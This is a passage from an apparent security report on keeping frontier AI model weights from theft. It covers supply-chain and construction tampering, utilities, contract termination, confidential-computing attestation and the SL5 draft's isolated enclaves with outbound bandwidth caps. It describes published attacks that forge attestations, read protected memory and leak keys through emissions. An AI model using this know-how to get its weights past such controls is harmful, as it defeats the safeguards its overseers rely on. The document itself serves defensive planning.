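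How well sampling works depends on how many servers an attacker has altered. Suppose the lab buys 12,500 servers and inspects 125 at random, and that its inspectors always recognise an alteration. If the attacker altered every server, the first inspection would reveal it. The lab would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one altered server if the attacker altered 1% of them, and a 1% chance if the attacker altered only one.

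To guard against an attacker who alters a few selected machines, the lab depends more on the chain of custody, a record of who held each machine throughout its journey. The lab can seal the crates, send its own guards with them and refuse any delivery with a broken seal or a gap in the record. It can also hide the destination for as long as possible, so that a spy in a warehouse doesn't know which crates to open.

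Deliveries continue after the site opens. The earlier estimate of 8 to 21 broken servers a day at a site of this size comes to about 2,900 to 7,700 a year, and many will need new parts. Replacement parts are easy to target because the supplier may know exactly which customer is waiting for them. The lab can reduce this risk by buying spares in bulk with the original machines, keeping them locked up and choosing each replacement at random.

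These measures mainly protect against anyone who handles the hardware after it leaves the chip factory. None of them would catch a dormant Trojan that NVIDIA or TSMC had built into every chip.

### What a lab gives up when it leaves a hyperscaler

A hyperscaler has more influence over its suppliers than an AI lab does. Epoch AI found that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and AI memory by value in 2025. Google and Amazon can therefore build security features into their own chips and negotiate directly with the factories. A lab that buys finished accelerators has to ask the vendor for such features, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the small number of vendors reduces buyers' leverage.

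The lab also has to ask early, because security features must be in the design before it goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to approach vendors while a chip is still being designed. Vendors will probably at least consider requests from a lab that plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, as Anthropic does. But the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits secure chip factories, is closed to private companies, whatever their budget, unless they are working on a government contract.

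Hyperscalers also design other parts of their servers. Amazon told Bloomberg in 2018 that it used its own designs for critical processors, servers, storage systems and networking equipment (quoted in MacSurfer, 2018). Google fits its servers with its own security chip, Titan, which checks the firmware when a machine starts. More outside companies handle an ordinary server board, and many customers use the same model, so an attacker can buy one and study it.

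Outside factories still build the custom boards. In-house design protects the hyperscaler from a dishonest board designer, but only inspection can show whether the factory built what the hyperscaler ordered.

### Counting the vendors in one case

Suppose a lab moves from a cluster of Amazon's Trainium chips to Blackwell racks in its own data center. According to Epoch AI, Marvell and Alchip help Amazon develop Trainium. The table assumes that each case has one memory supplier and one assembler, and that AWS writes its own BMC firmware.

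| Job | Trainium cluster run by AWS | Blackwell racks in the lab's own hall |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the accelerator | AWS, with Marvell or Alchip | NVIDIA |
| Making and packaging the chip | TSMC | TSMC |
| Making the memory | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| Assembling the servers | A contract manufacturer | Foxconn or Wistron |
| Writing the BMC firmware | AWS | A firmware company |
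| Running the cluster | AWS | The lab |
| **Outside companies** | **5** | **5** |

The number stays at five. It would fall to four if NVIDIA supplied the BMC firmware itself, and rise to six if the lab bought its racks through a server brand such as Dell. Counting host processors, disks and optical links would lengthen both lists.

The move changes those companies' roles more than their number. AWS operates the Trainium cluster, so it can log in and read the weights. After the move, none of the five outside companies has a login, so each would have to rely on something hidden in its product to read the weights.

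A lab that rents Blackwell racks from a neocloud gains more clearly from moving to its own data center, because it can keep the same hardware vendors and remove one operator. If a lab instead installed Google's chips in its own data center, Google would no longer operate them but would still be their designer.

### Builders and the systems they leave behind

More companies work on a construction project than on a server. The lab or developer hires a main contractor, who hires others to pour concrete, lay cables and install doors, cameras and cooling. Those companies hire subcontractors too, so the owner may never meet the person who wires the data hall. Thiergart and colleagues want each hardware supplier to pass its security obligations on to its own suppliers, and a lab could require the same of builders.

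A dishonest builder could hide a listening device in a wall, run a cable through a duct that outsiders can reach, or keep copies of the plans. A hidden transmitter would take a long time to send a terabyte of weights, but even at one bit per second it could send a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. IAPS warns that attackers can work out such keys from a machine's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker with the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, so a builder could seldom steal a model without help but could make another thief's job much easier.

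Builders also install the building-control software, which runs the chillers, pumps and alarms and sometimes the door locks and cameras. The installer may keep a remote login for maintenance. Someone who misused that login could stop the cooling or unlock a door for an accomplice. The security company Lava ranks insecure facility systems sixth among ten risks to AI data centers, according to SecurityWeek. Lava considers them generally easier to detect and recover from than tampered hardware.

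Even a contractor with no control over the building can give attackers a way into the owner's network. In 2013, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to break into the American retailer Target and steal about 40 million payment-card numbers. The contractor said it had used its connection to Target only for billing, contracts and project management.

An owner can change every password when the builders leave, close their remote access and keep the building-control system on a separate network from the BMCs. A tenant often can't, because the landlord still needs the system to run the building.

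### The embassy that the KGB helped to build

The new US embassy in Moscow is the best-known example of compromised construction. Work began in 1979 with Soviet labour and materials. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) recounts that the Americans accepted concrete sections made off site without American supervision. They also gave the builders plans that named each office, which showed the KGB where the sensitive rooms would be.

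The Americans had expected bugs and thought they could neutralise them. But the workers had altered steel reinforcing bars to act as transmitters, and had mixed loose electronic parts, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times article *Tiny U.S. Embassy ‘Bugs’ Called Decoys for Big Ones* claimed that the small devices were meant to distract from whole prefabricated sections that could transmit. They also said that some devices switched on only after a year or two, in which case a clean scan when the builders left would have been weak evidence that the building was free of bugs.

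The design team was also a risk. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* cites a Senate report that found the American architects had employed a Soviet structural engineer on the embassy design for about five months.

American officials confirmed the bugging in 1982 and 1983 but did not stop construction until August 1985, when the building was 65% complete. In 1987, the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended demolishing it. The committee thought removing the bugs would probably take longer than rebuilding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Demolition of U.S. Chancery*. It also found that the United States had sacrificed security to build quickly and cheaply. Any lab in a hurry to open a data center faces the same temptation.

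In December 1991, the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador the plans for the bugs. The ambassador replied that if he used the building, people would assume the KGB had handed over only three-quarters of the plans. The United States eventually tore off the top floors and built new ones for its sensitive work. Contractors needed top-secret clearance, and armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland. The embassy opened in 2000 at a cost of more than $370 million.

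The Soviet Union had been far more careful with its new embassy in Washington. The architect John Carl Warnecke said the Soviets found American bugs in the apartment buildings there in 1979. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bid to ‘Bug’ Soviet Embassy Told* (1987), they then X-rayed every inch of steel the night before it went up and refused any concrete made elsewhere. They labelled rooms vaguely on the plans and stopped work when they had doubts. About 30 Soviet overseers watched 100 American workers in Washington, while 20 to 30 Americans watched as many as 800 Soviet workers in Moscow.

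US government rules for secure buildings now require much of this planning in advance, including a construction security plan under the directive ICD 705. The full Soviet approach would be hard to apply to a large data center. Anthropic expected its sites with Fluidstack to create about 2,400 construction jobs. At the Soviet ratio of overseers to workers, it would need about 720 overseers, almost as many as the 800 permanent staff it expected at the sites. A lab could apply the strictest rules only to the data halls, the cable routes and the rooms where people handle keys.

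Moscow was also an extreme case because the builders worked for the government the embassy had to keep out. A lab that builds in its own country can choose contractors who don't work for a government it has to keep out. IAPS expects that power shortages and permit delays will push many AI data centers outside the West, where the danger is closer to the one in Moscow.

### Commissioning a site or leasing a finished one

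A lab that commissions a data center can choose the builders, supervise the concrete work, photograph the walls before anyone closes them and restrict who sees the full plans. A tenant who moves in later can sweep the rooms for devices and replace the locks, but can't easily examine the inside of a concrete floor. IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and some can't be added later.

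Developers sometimes build data center shells before they have found a tenant, and at that stage they are unlikely to screen their workers for foreign spies. But the spies don't know who will move in either, and bugging every shell would be expensive. A lab that announces a new campus before construction begins lets spies identify which contractors to approach.

A tenant that arrives late may still be able to control the fit-out, when contractors install the racks, cables and inner doors. This work is closest to the machines, so supervising it partly makes up for the earlier construction the tenant did not supervise.

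A lab doesn't need to own a data center to supervise its construction. If it signs a lease before construction starts, it can negotiate the right to approve subcontractors and inspect their work. A lab that buys a finished building knows no more about what is inside the walls than a tenant would.

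## Power, cooling and network lines as risks to uptime and to secrecy

Power lines, pipes and fibre-optic cables connect even a self-owned data center to other companies. These companies remain in the trusted computing base (TCB), but most of them only because they could disrupt the data center's availability.

### What each supplier could do alone

If the grid operator cuts power to a cluster during a training run, batteries typically keep the machines going for a few minutes while any backup generators start. If no generator starts, the accelerators shut down and their memory loses its contents, including the unencrypted weights, leaving only the encrypted copies in storage. When power returns, the lab restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and repeats the work done since then.

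Grid operators sometimes have a legal right to interrupt supply. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes two Texas arrangements in which a data center draws on an existing power plant. If the state's grid operator orders it, the data center must use less power or switch to backup within 30 minutes.

A telecom carrier is in a different position because the lab's data passes through its cables. The lab encrypts the data before it leaves the site, so the carrier can copy only the encrypted version. The carrier can still see when data moves and how much, which might reveal that the lab is sending a finished model to another site. It could also store the traffic and try to break the encryption later.

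If the encryption failed, the carrier would become part of the TCB for confidentiality. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even the paired encryption devices they require can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. They also cap the rate at which data may leave the rooms that hold the weights, so larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to split one training run across several sites. A lab with a campus big enough for the whole run would depend less on carriers.

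| Supplier | What it could do alone | What it would need to get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Cut the power | Very precise measurements, or help from inside |
| Gas supplier or pipeline company | Stop on-site generators | A way into the halls |
| Water company | Stop cooling systems that evaporate water | A way into the halls |
| Cooling plant operator | Overheat the machines until they shut down | Unwatched access to the racks |
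| Telecom carrier | Cut the links; record encrypted traffic | The keys, or a flaw in the encryption |
| Landlord | End the lease | A way into the halls |
| Cloud company | End the contract | Often nothing more than its existing access |

### Signals that leak out

Chips draw more current for some operations than for others, so a power line carries faint traces of what they are computing. Researchers have recovered encryption keys from small devices such as smart cards by measuring these traces up close. A data center is a much harder target because thousands of machines share the supply, and the utility's meter records only their total power use.

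Holbrook and colleagues report that total power demand at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. A utility could probably tell from such swings when a large training run starts and stops, but not what the model has learned. Even if a power line leaked 1,000 readable bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 250 years to leak. An encryption key is a more realistic target because it is much smaller, as it was for a builder's hidden transmitter.

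Computers also give off weak radio signals that a sensitive receiver nearby might pick up. Thiergart and colleagues require shielding to keep these signals inside the Red Zones, and dedicated power conditioning in each zone to keep the machines' activity from showing on the outside power supply. They ban wireless devices and require that pipes, ducts and cables leave no gaps in the barrier. Racks that process the most sensitive models get their own shielded enclosures.

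The draft leaves some details open, including how strong the rack shielding should be and how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share. It calls for building in as much of the protection as is feasible during construction. This favours a lab that commissions its own site, since a tenant can install shielded racks but may not be allowed to rebuild the walls or the power supply.

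Nobody is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model through a data center's power lines or radio emissions. Shielding against such leaks is probably a poor use of money for a lab that still worries mainly about stolen passwords. It makes more sense against the attackers that security level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop, who have the time and equipment to try unusual methods.

### Disturbances and emergencies

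An unstable power supply or poor cooling can make a chip miscalculate instead of shutting down. Such errors took Meta's engineers up to several days to trace, so a supplier that caused them might go unnoticed for a while. That would put the supplier in the TCB for integrity. But grid power passes through transformers, batteries and converters before it reaches a chip, and a utility can't choose which numbers to change. It might spoil a training run, but it could hardly plant a particular flaw in the model. Someone who controls the cooling or power equipment inside the building has a better chance of causing errors, but is no more able to choose which ones.

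Emergencies are also dangerous because they bring in people the lab has not vetted. The escorts that the SL5 draft requires can't follow firefighters into a burning hall. NIST's guidance on two-person approval, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, advises organisations to consider the risk such rules pose when safety requires an immediate response. Fire codes also often require electric locks on exit routes to release when an alarm sounds.

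An attacker could cause a fault and send an accomplice in with the repair crew. To prepare for this, the lab can set the machines to shut down automatically in an evacuation, which clears the readable weights from memory, and search the halls for new devices before restarting. A lab that owns its data center can rehearse these steps with the local fire service, while a tenant has to work within the landlord's emergency plan.

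### What an on-site power plant changes

Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from gas, because connecting a large site to the grid can take years. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 189 gigawatts of gas capacity in development in the United States in August 2026 to supply data centers directly, of which only 16.9 gigawatts was under construction. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites an estimate that 4.9 gigawatts was already operating.

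Martos told Axios in *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) that it is nearly impossible to guess which proposals have a real chance. Equipment orders are a better guide than announcements. By September, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for AI sites. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will supply Anthropic with about 2.5 gigawatts, or a quarter of the power at the sites the project could identify.

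A site with its own gas-fired power plant depends less on the grid operator but needs a gas supplier and a pipeline company. If its pipeline contract is "interruptible", the pipeline company can reduce deliveries when capacity runs short. Some turbines also need a constant supply of water to limit their emissions, which makes the site more dependent on the water company.

The plant also needs people to run it. Companies such as VoltaGrid sell electricity from generators they bring to the site, and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy does most of the installation and maintenance for its customers. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, engines of this make run 60,000 to 80,000 hours between major overhauls. If each engine runs 8,000 hours a year, the campus would need at least 50 major overhauls a year,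 or about one a week. The mechanics don't need to enter the data halls, so a fence between the plant and the halls can keep them out of the TCB for confidentiality.

An off-grid plant may be less reliable than a good grid connection. Some projects that Holbrook and colleagues studied plan for 99% to 99.9% uptime while off the grid, which allows between nine hours and nearly four days of outage a year. The projects expect a later grid connection to cut that downtime about tenfold. Training can also damage the plant, because rapid swings in power demand wear out the turbines' shafts. Colossus 1 needed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth these swings.

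Permits are another risk. Mississippi let turbines for Colossus 2 run for up to a year without an air permit, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. A lab that generates its own power can therefore lose it through a lawsuit that would not affect a grid customer.

On-site generation mainly lets a lab open a data center sooner and, when combined with the grid, have fewer outages. It does almost nothing to keep the weights secret. Its one small benefit to secrecy is hiding the site's power demand from an outside utility, but the plant's operator sees that demand instead.

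### Ninety days' notice

A cloud company or landlord can also stop the work by ending the contract, and ownership does remove this risk. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX under two agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October share prospectus, which gives their terms. Either company may cancel on 90 days' written notice once an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore take back the computing under the first agreement by early April and the second by the end of May. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can leave its own SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice from 2027.

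Ninety days is enough time to move the weights but far too little to build a replacement. Anthropic might get even less. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause.

In January 2021, Amazon cut off cloud service to the social network Parler because Parler had not removed violent posts. Amazon gave it little more than a day's notice. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix the problem, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service.

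A long data center lease offers much of the protection of ownership, because the landlord normally can't end it early unless the tenant breaks its terms. Anthropic has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

A signed contract doesn't guarantee that a lab will get the computing it ordered. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments is conditional, for example on a supplier finding financing, or can be terminated. A lab that builds its own site no longer relies on a supplier's lenders, but it usually needs lenders of its own, who could take the site if the lab stopped paying.

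### The price of a lost week and a leaked copy

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing can earn $100 billion a year from customers. At that rate, losing a week would cost about $1.9 billion. This figure is probably too high for most labs, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week from all its clusters.

An outage at a training cluster wastes computing and delays the next model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, losing all of this computing for a week would waste about $370 million.

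The cost of a leak is harder to estimate. If a lab with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue lost 20% of it for six months because customers could use the stolen model elsewhere, the leak would cost $6.8 billion. A 10% loss for three months would cost $1.7 billion, slightly less than the lost week. But the leak would continue after that, while an outage ends when the power comes back.

Adding the risks to uptime and secrecy together can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a one-gigawatt site loses a week every two years, which is close to 99% uptime, and has a 1% chance a year of a $6.8 billion leak. The lab could add a grid connection that cuts outages tenfold. Or it could keep a second copy of the model at a backup site, which halves the losses from outages but doubles the chance of a leak because more people have access to the weights. These inputs are invented, apart from the revenue figures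 behind them.

| Expected loss per year | Original site | With a grid connection | With a backup site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost weeks | $950 million | $95 million | $475 million |
| Leaked weights | $68 million | $68 million | $136 million |
| Total | $1,018 million | $163 million | $611 million |

The grid connection lowers the total by 84% but doesn't make theft less likely. The backup site lowers it by 40% but makes theft twice as likely. A lab that looked only at the total would count both as security improvements.

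The table also leaves out harm to others, such as attacks carried out with the stolen model. If the total cost of a leak, including that harm, exceeded about $48 billion, the backup site would do more harm than good. The lab bears the full cost of an outage but only part of the cost of a leak, so it has a reason to spend too much on uptime and too little on secrecy. It could avoid this by capping the yearly chance of theft and comparing outage costs only among designs that stay under the cap.

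## Attested hardware as another way to remove the operator

A lab can also shrink its trusted computing base (TCB) by letting the operator keep running the machines but preventing it from reading the weights. Confidential computing does this by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the hardware whose memory administrators can't read. In an AI cluster, the TEE is often a whole virtual machine together with its attached GPUs.

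### From encrypted file to running model

The weights stay encrypted until the machine proves which software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper that Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, contains a reference design for running finished models this way. The main steps are:

1. The lab encrypts the weights, stores the file at the operator's site and puts the key on a key server.
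2. The operator starts the machine. As the firmware and software load, the hardware takes a "measurement" of them, which is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key. This signed statement is the attestation, and it includes a public key that the protected program has just created.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the versions the lab has approved.
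5. If they match, the key server sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only the protected program can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar sequence in which the GPU can also supply a signed report. A separate attestation service checks the evidence and may query NVIDIA's or Intel's verification services.

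If the operator alters the software, the measurement changes and the key server does not release the key. The operator can still copy the encrypted file and try to break the encryption later.

### Who leaves the TCB and who joins it

Attested hardware removes host administrators and the hypervisor from the TCB for confidentiality, though the platform operator can still switch the machines off. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* includes a trust table in which the operator is trusted to launch the machines correctly and keep them available, but not trusted with readable weights, keys or memory contents.

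Unlike a private data center, attestation also helps with models that a lab sells through other companies' clouds. It could stop those companies from reading their copies of the models while still letting the lab sell through them.

In exchange, the lab has to trust whoever controls the key server. The most convenient choice is the cloud's own key service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the operator could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the lab's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the access policy. The lab can avoid the first problem by running the key server on its own hardware. It would then need to own a small, well-guarded room instead of a whole data center, but building a secure key server is difficult.

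The developers of the protected software are in the trusted computing base because their program handles readable weights. An attestation proves that the approved program is running, but that program may be malicious or badly written. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting both the lab and the operator inspect the source code, and using a build process that anyone can repeat so that each party can confirm the finished program matches the source.

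The chip vendor was already in the TCB, but with attestation the key server also relies on the vendor's certificates to identify genuine chips, so a malicious vendor could certify a fake one. Outsiders also have trouble checking the vendor's work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

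### Physical attacks

Commercial confidential computing isn't designed to stop someone who can open the server. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats its protected virtual machines don't cover. Such attacks used to seem expensive; one earlier estimate was about $170,000 for the equipment.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) reported using less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment to extract attestation-signing keys from fully updated Intel servers. With such a key, they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and they ran GPU software with no protection while passing NVIDIA's confidential-computing check. They also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

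*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) discloses an attack that requires $159 worth of parts and one brief visit to the machine. It affects three confidential-computing systems for servers, Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory and made a tampered machine pass attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they could read the memory only in TDX's default mode. But the forged attestation also works in the stricter mode, and that could be enough to steal a model, because the key server would send the key to the thief's machine.

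Intel (2025) had already called two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, out of scope and said it would not issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), although the new attack worked on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the underlying memory encryption with an update to existing chips.

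Intel advised customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. A lab that uses confidential computing in a rented building therefore still has to trust whoever controls that building. That puts the people inside the building back in the TCB, which is the best technical argument for a lab to control its own site.

### Which machine is asking for the key?

A forged attestation is most dangerous if the key server accepts any genuine chip. A thief could then extract a signing key from a server at home and use it to request the decryption key for the weights on behalf of a machine in someone else's data center. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure locations.

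A lab that owns its machines can record each processor's identity on arrival and guard the processor from then on, while a tenant has to rely on the operator's list of processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine should vouch for it alongside the chip vendor, and notes that guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. That helps a lab that trusts its operator, but not one trying to remove the operator from its TCB.

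Even a genuine attestation doesn't prove where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

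### How the two routes compare

If the key server accepts only listed machines, a thief needs both control of a server's software and physical access to that server to carry out either *TEE.fail* or *DDRop*. An administrator who never enters the data halls can't do this alone, and neither can a technician without a login. The operating company can, because it can order an administrator and a technician to work together.

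Suppose a site has 50 administrators with logins and 100 other people who can enter the halls. As in the earlier examples, each person independently has a 0.1% chance a year of being compromised, and an outside operator has a 1% chance of failing as a whole. Without attestation, any one of the 150 people could steal the weights, assuming those without logins have the necessary skills. With attestation, a theft requires either one compromised person from each group or a failure of the operator as a whole.

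| Arrangement | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|
| Rented, no attestation | 14.8% |
| Own site, no attestation | 13.9% |
| Rented, with attestation | 1.5% |
| Own site, with attestation | 0.5% |

Attestation lowers the risk far more than ownership does, because it stops 150 people from acting alone. But most of the remaining 1.5% risk comes from the operator, and owning the site removes that part. The lab also has to keep its administrators separate from the people who can enter the halls. If ten of the administrators could enter, the risk with both attestation and ownership would rise to about 1.4%.

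These numbers leave out the key server's staff and assume that the protection has no flaws that an administrator could exploit remotely. In 2026, researchers found several such flaws in AMD processors:

- *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could read and alter protected memory, or forge attestations, using software alone.
- *SKYFALL* showed that software with high privileges could recover data from protected virtual machines.
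- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software attack on older EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret behind their attestation keys.

Each attack puts host administrators back in the TCB on the affected machines. When a vendor fixes a flaw, the lab also has to stop its key server from accepting the old version. Otherwise, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, an attacker could start the vulnerable software and receive the key. A lab that runs the hosts itself is less exposed while it waits for a fix, because it has no outside operator who could exploit the flaw.

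### The cost in speed

On recent hardware, protection only slightly reduces the speed at which a lab can serve a finished model. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. A well-configured model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. The loss reached 14% when the model gave short answers, and 30–40% with some standard software that Asad and Grunseid had not adapted. Both work at Confidential.ai, but their best results are consistent with NVIDIA's claim in *Confidential AI Solutions* that protected GPUs reach up to 98% of normal performance.

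Older hardware may lose more throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two models lost 17.7% and 21.1% on a single H100. Some of that loss may come from software, since Asad and Grunseid found that configuration made a large difference.

Protection slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, which the hardware has to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10–13% on eight GPUs, and 24% when they used a more compact number format. An overhead of 10–13% would add 9 to 12 days to a 90-day run.

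Frontier training runs use thousands of servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much protecting the traffic between servers slows training. On their system, data cannot move directly between a GPU and the network card when protection is on, so it has to pass through the CPU. The protected link between GPU and CPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while the network cards often paired with such GPUs can handle about 50. Protection would therefore probably slow training across many servers by much more than 13%. A new standard for connecting devices securely could restore direct transfers, but it needs hardware and drivers that were not yet available for their system.

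NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA says the system's chips are in full production. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still need about 1,400 such racks, and traffic between racks would leave the protected area.

For now, attestation is a practical alternative to ownership for serving models but not for the largest training runs. A lab that trains on ordinary rented machines exposes the weights to the operator before it encrypts them for serving. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training outside their design, but they suggest either training the most sensitive models inside a TEE or destroying the unencrypted copies as soon as training ends.

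### What current accelerators lack

For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends TEEs that resist physical attack, which vendors don't claim for the main commercial products. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself even if the host is hostile. It should control who can read its memory, encrypt its links to other chips, run only signed code, and detect or resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data.

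NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators fall short because they rely on a TEE in the CPU for memory isolation and code checks. This is a serious weakness because *TEE.fail* and *DDRop* both attack the CPU's protection. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the TCB.

Thiergart and colleagues also worry that a host could combine approved operations in a way that leaks the weights. Current accelerators cannot prevent this. The firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, or the lab could allow only larger blocks of code that it has already checked. They are unsure whether either approach would work for training, or whether suitable accelerators will be available by their target of 2028 or 2029.

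Papers also disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the weights in the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says this generation introduced such encryption. *CloakLM* (2026) says the hardware controls access to the memory but leaves the weights unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. *CloakLM* is probably right, because the earlier paper appeared before any cloud offered these chips with protection turned on.

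Chipmakers can build tamper-resistant products when customers ask for them. In November 2026, AMD announced versions of its Versal chips that resist sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. But these chips are for equipment outside data centers and cannot replace the accelerators that train frontier models.

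### Attestation on a company's own servers

A company can own its servers and still use attestation to limit what its staff can do. Apple built Private Cloud Compute this way to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. As Apple described it in 2024, the service runs on servers Apple designed around its own chips. Before sending a request, the phone checks a server's attestation against a public log of approved software. The software leaves out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, and Apple publishes it so that outside researchers can inspect it.

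Apple also guards against physical attacks. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks the server again when it reaches the data center. An outside observer monitors this process. A separate company relays requests and hides users' internet addresses, so someone who tampered with one server could not easily direct a chosen person's requests to it.

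Private Cloud Compute protects users' data from Apple's own staff. A frontier lab mainly wants to protect its weights, but it could use the same method. Its key server would release the weights only to listed software on listed machines, and several people would have to approve a change to either list. This would remove the lab's own host administrators from the TCB for confidentiality, which owning the building can't do.

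Outsiders would still have to trust Apple, because it designs the chips, certifies the servers and controls the site. The public log makes it harder for Apple to change the software secretly, but it can't reveal a backdoor in the chip. If a lab bought NVIDIA's accelerators, NVIDIA would certify the chips and the lab would guard them, so a dishonest lab would find it harder to fake an attestation to its customers. But unlike Apple, which designs its own chips, the lab would have to trust NVIDIA.

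*OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are also building systems that run language models inside TEEs. All three operate their own data centers, so they can combine attestation with control of the building. A lab that rents from Microsoft or Google would benefit from the attestation but would still depend on that company to keep intruders away from the hardware.

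## What the strictest published standards ask of a site's operator

A lab that depends on another company to keep intruders away from its hardware can specify in detail what that company must do. The strictest draft standard for AI data centers and the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence both call for close control over how people build and run a site, though neither requires a lab to own it. Some of that control has to begin before construction.

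### The SL5 draft's isolated network

The draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is mainly for a lab close to automating AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their SL5 network therefore has no connection to any outside network, including the internet, and the lab could not serve customers from it directly.

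The network can span several data centers and offices if every room connected to it meets the same building rules. It contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may link enclaves. In an enclave, only software that the lab has tested and signed may run, and nobody may write code interactively. Researchers and AI models try out new code elsewhere on the network, on confined machines with few privileges.

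Data from outside goes first to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for content designed to corrupt or mislead a model. A person then reviews some or all of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current screening won't stop a sophisticated attacker.

### How long a theft takes under a bandwidth cap

The enclaves' last defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which works even if nobody notices an intruder. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever the method of attack.

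Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate, because it depends on the model's size and the attacker. The table shows how long copying a model would take at four possible rates, and how much ordinary text each link could carry, assuming a token is about four characters, or 32 bits.

| Outbound cap | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 5 terabytes | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
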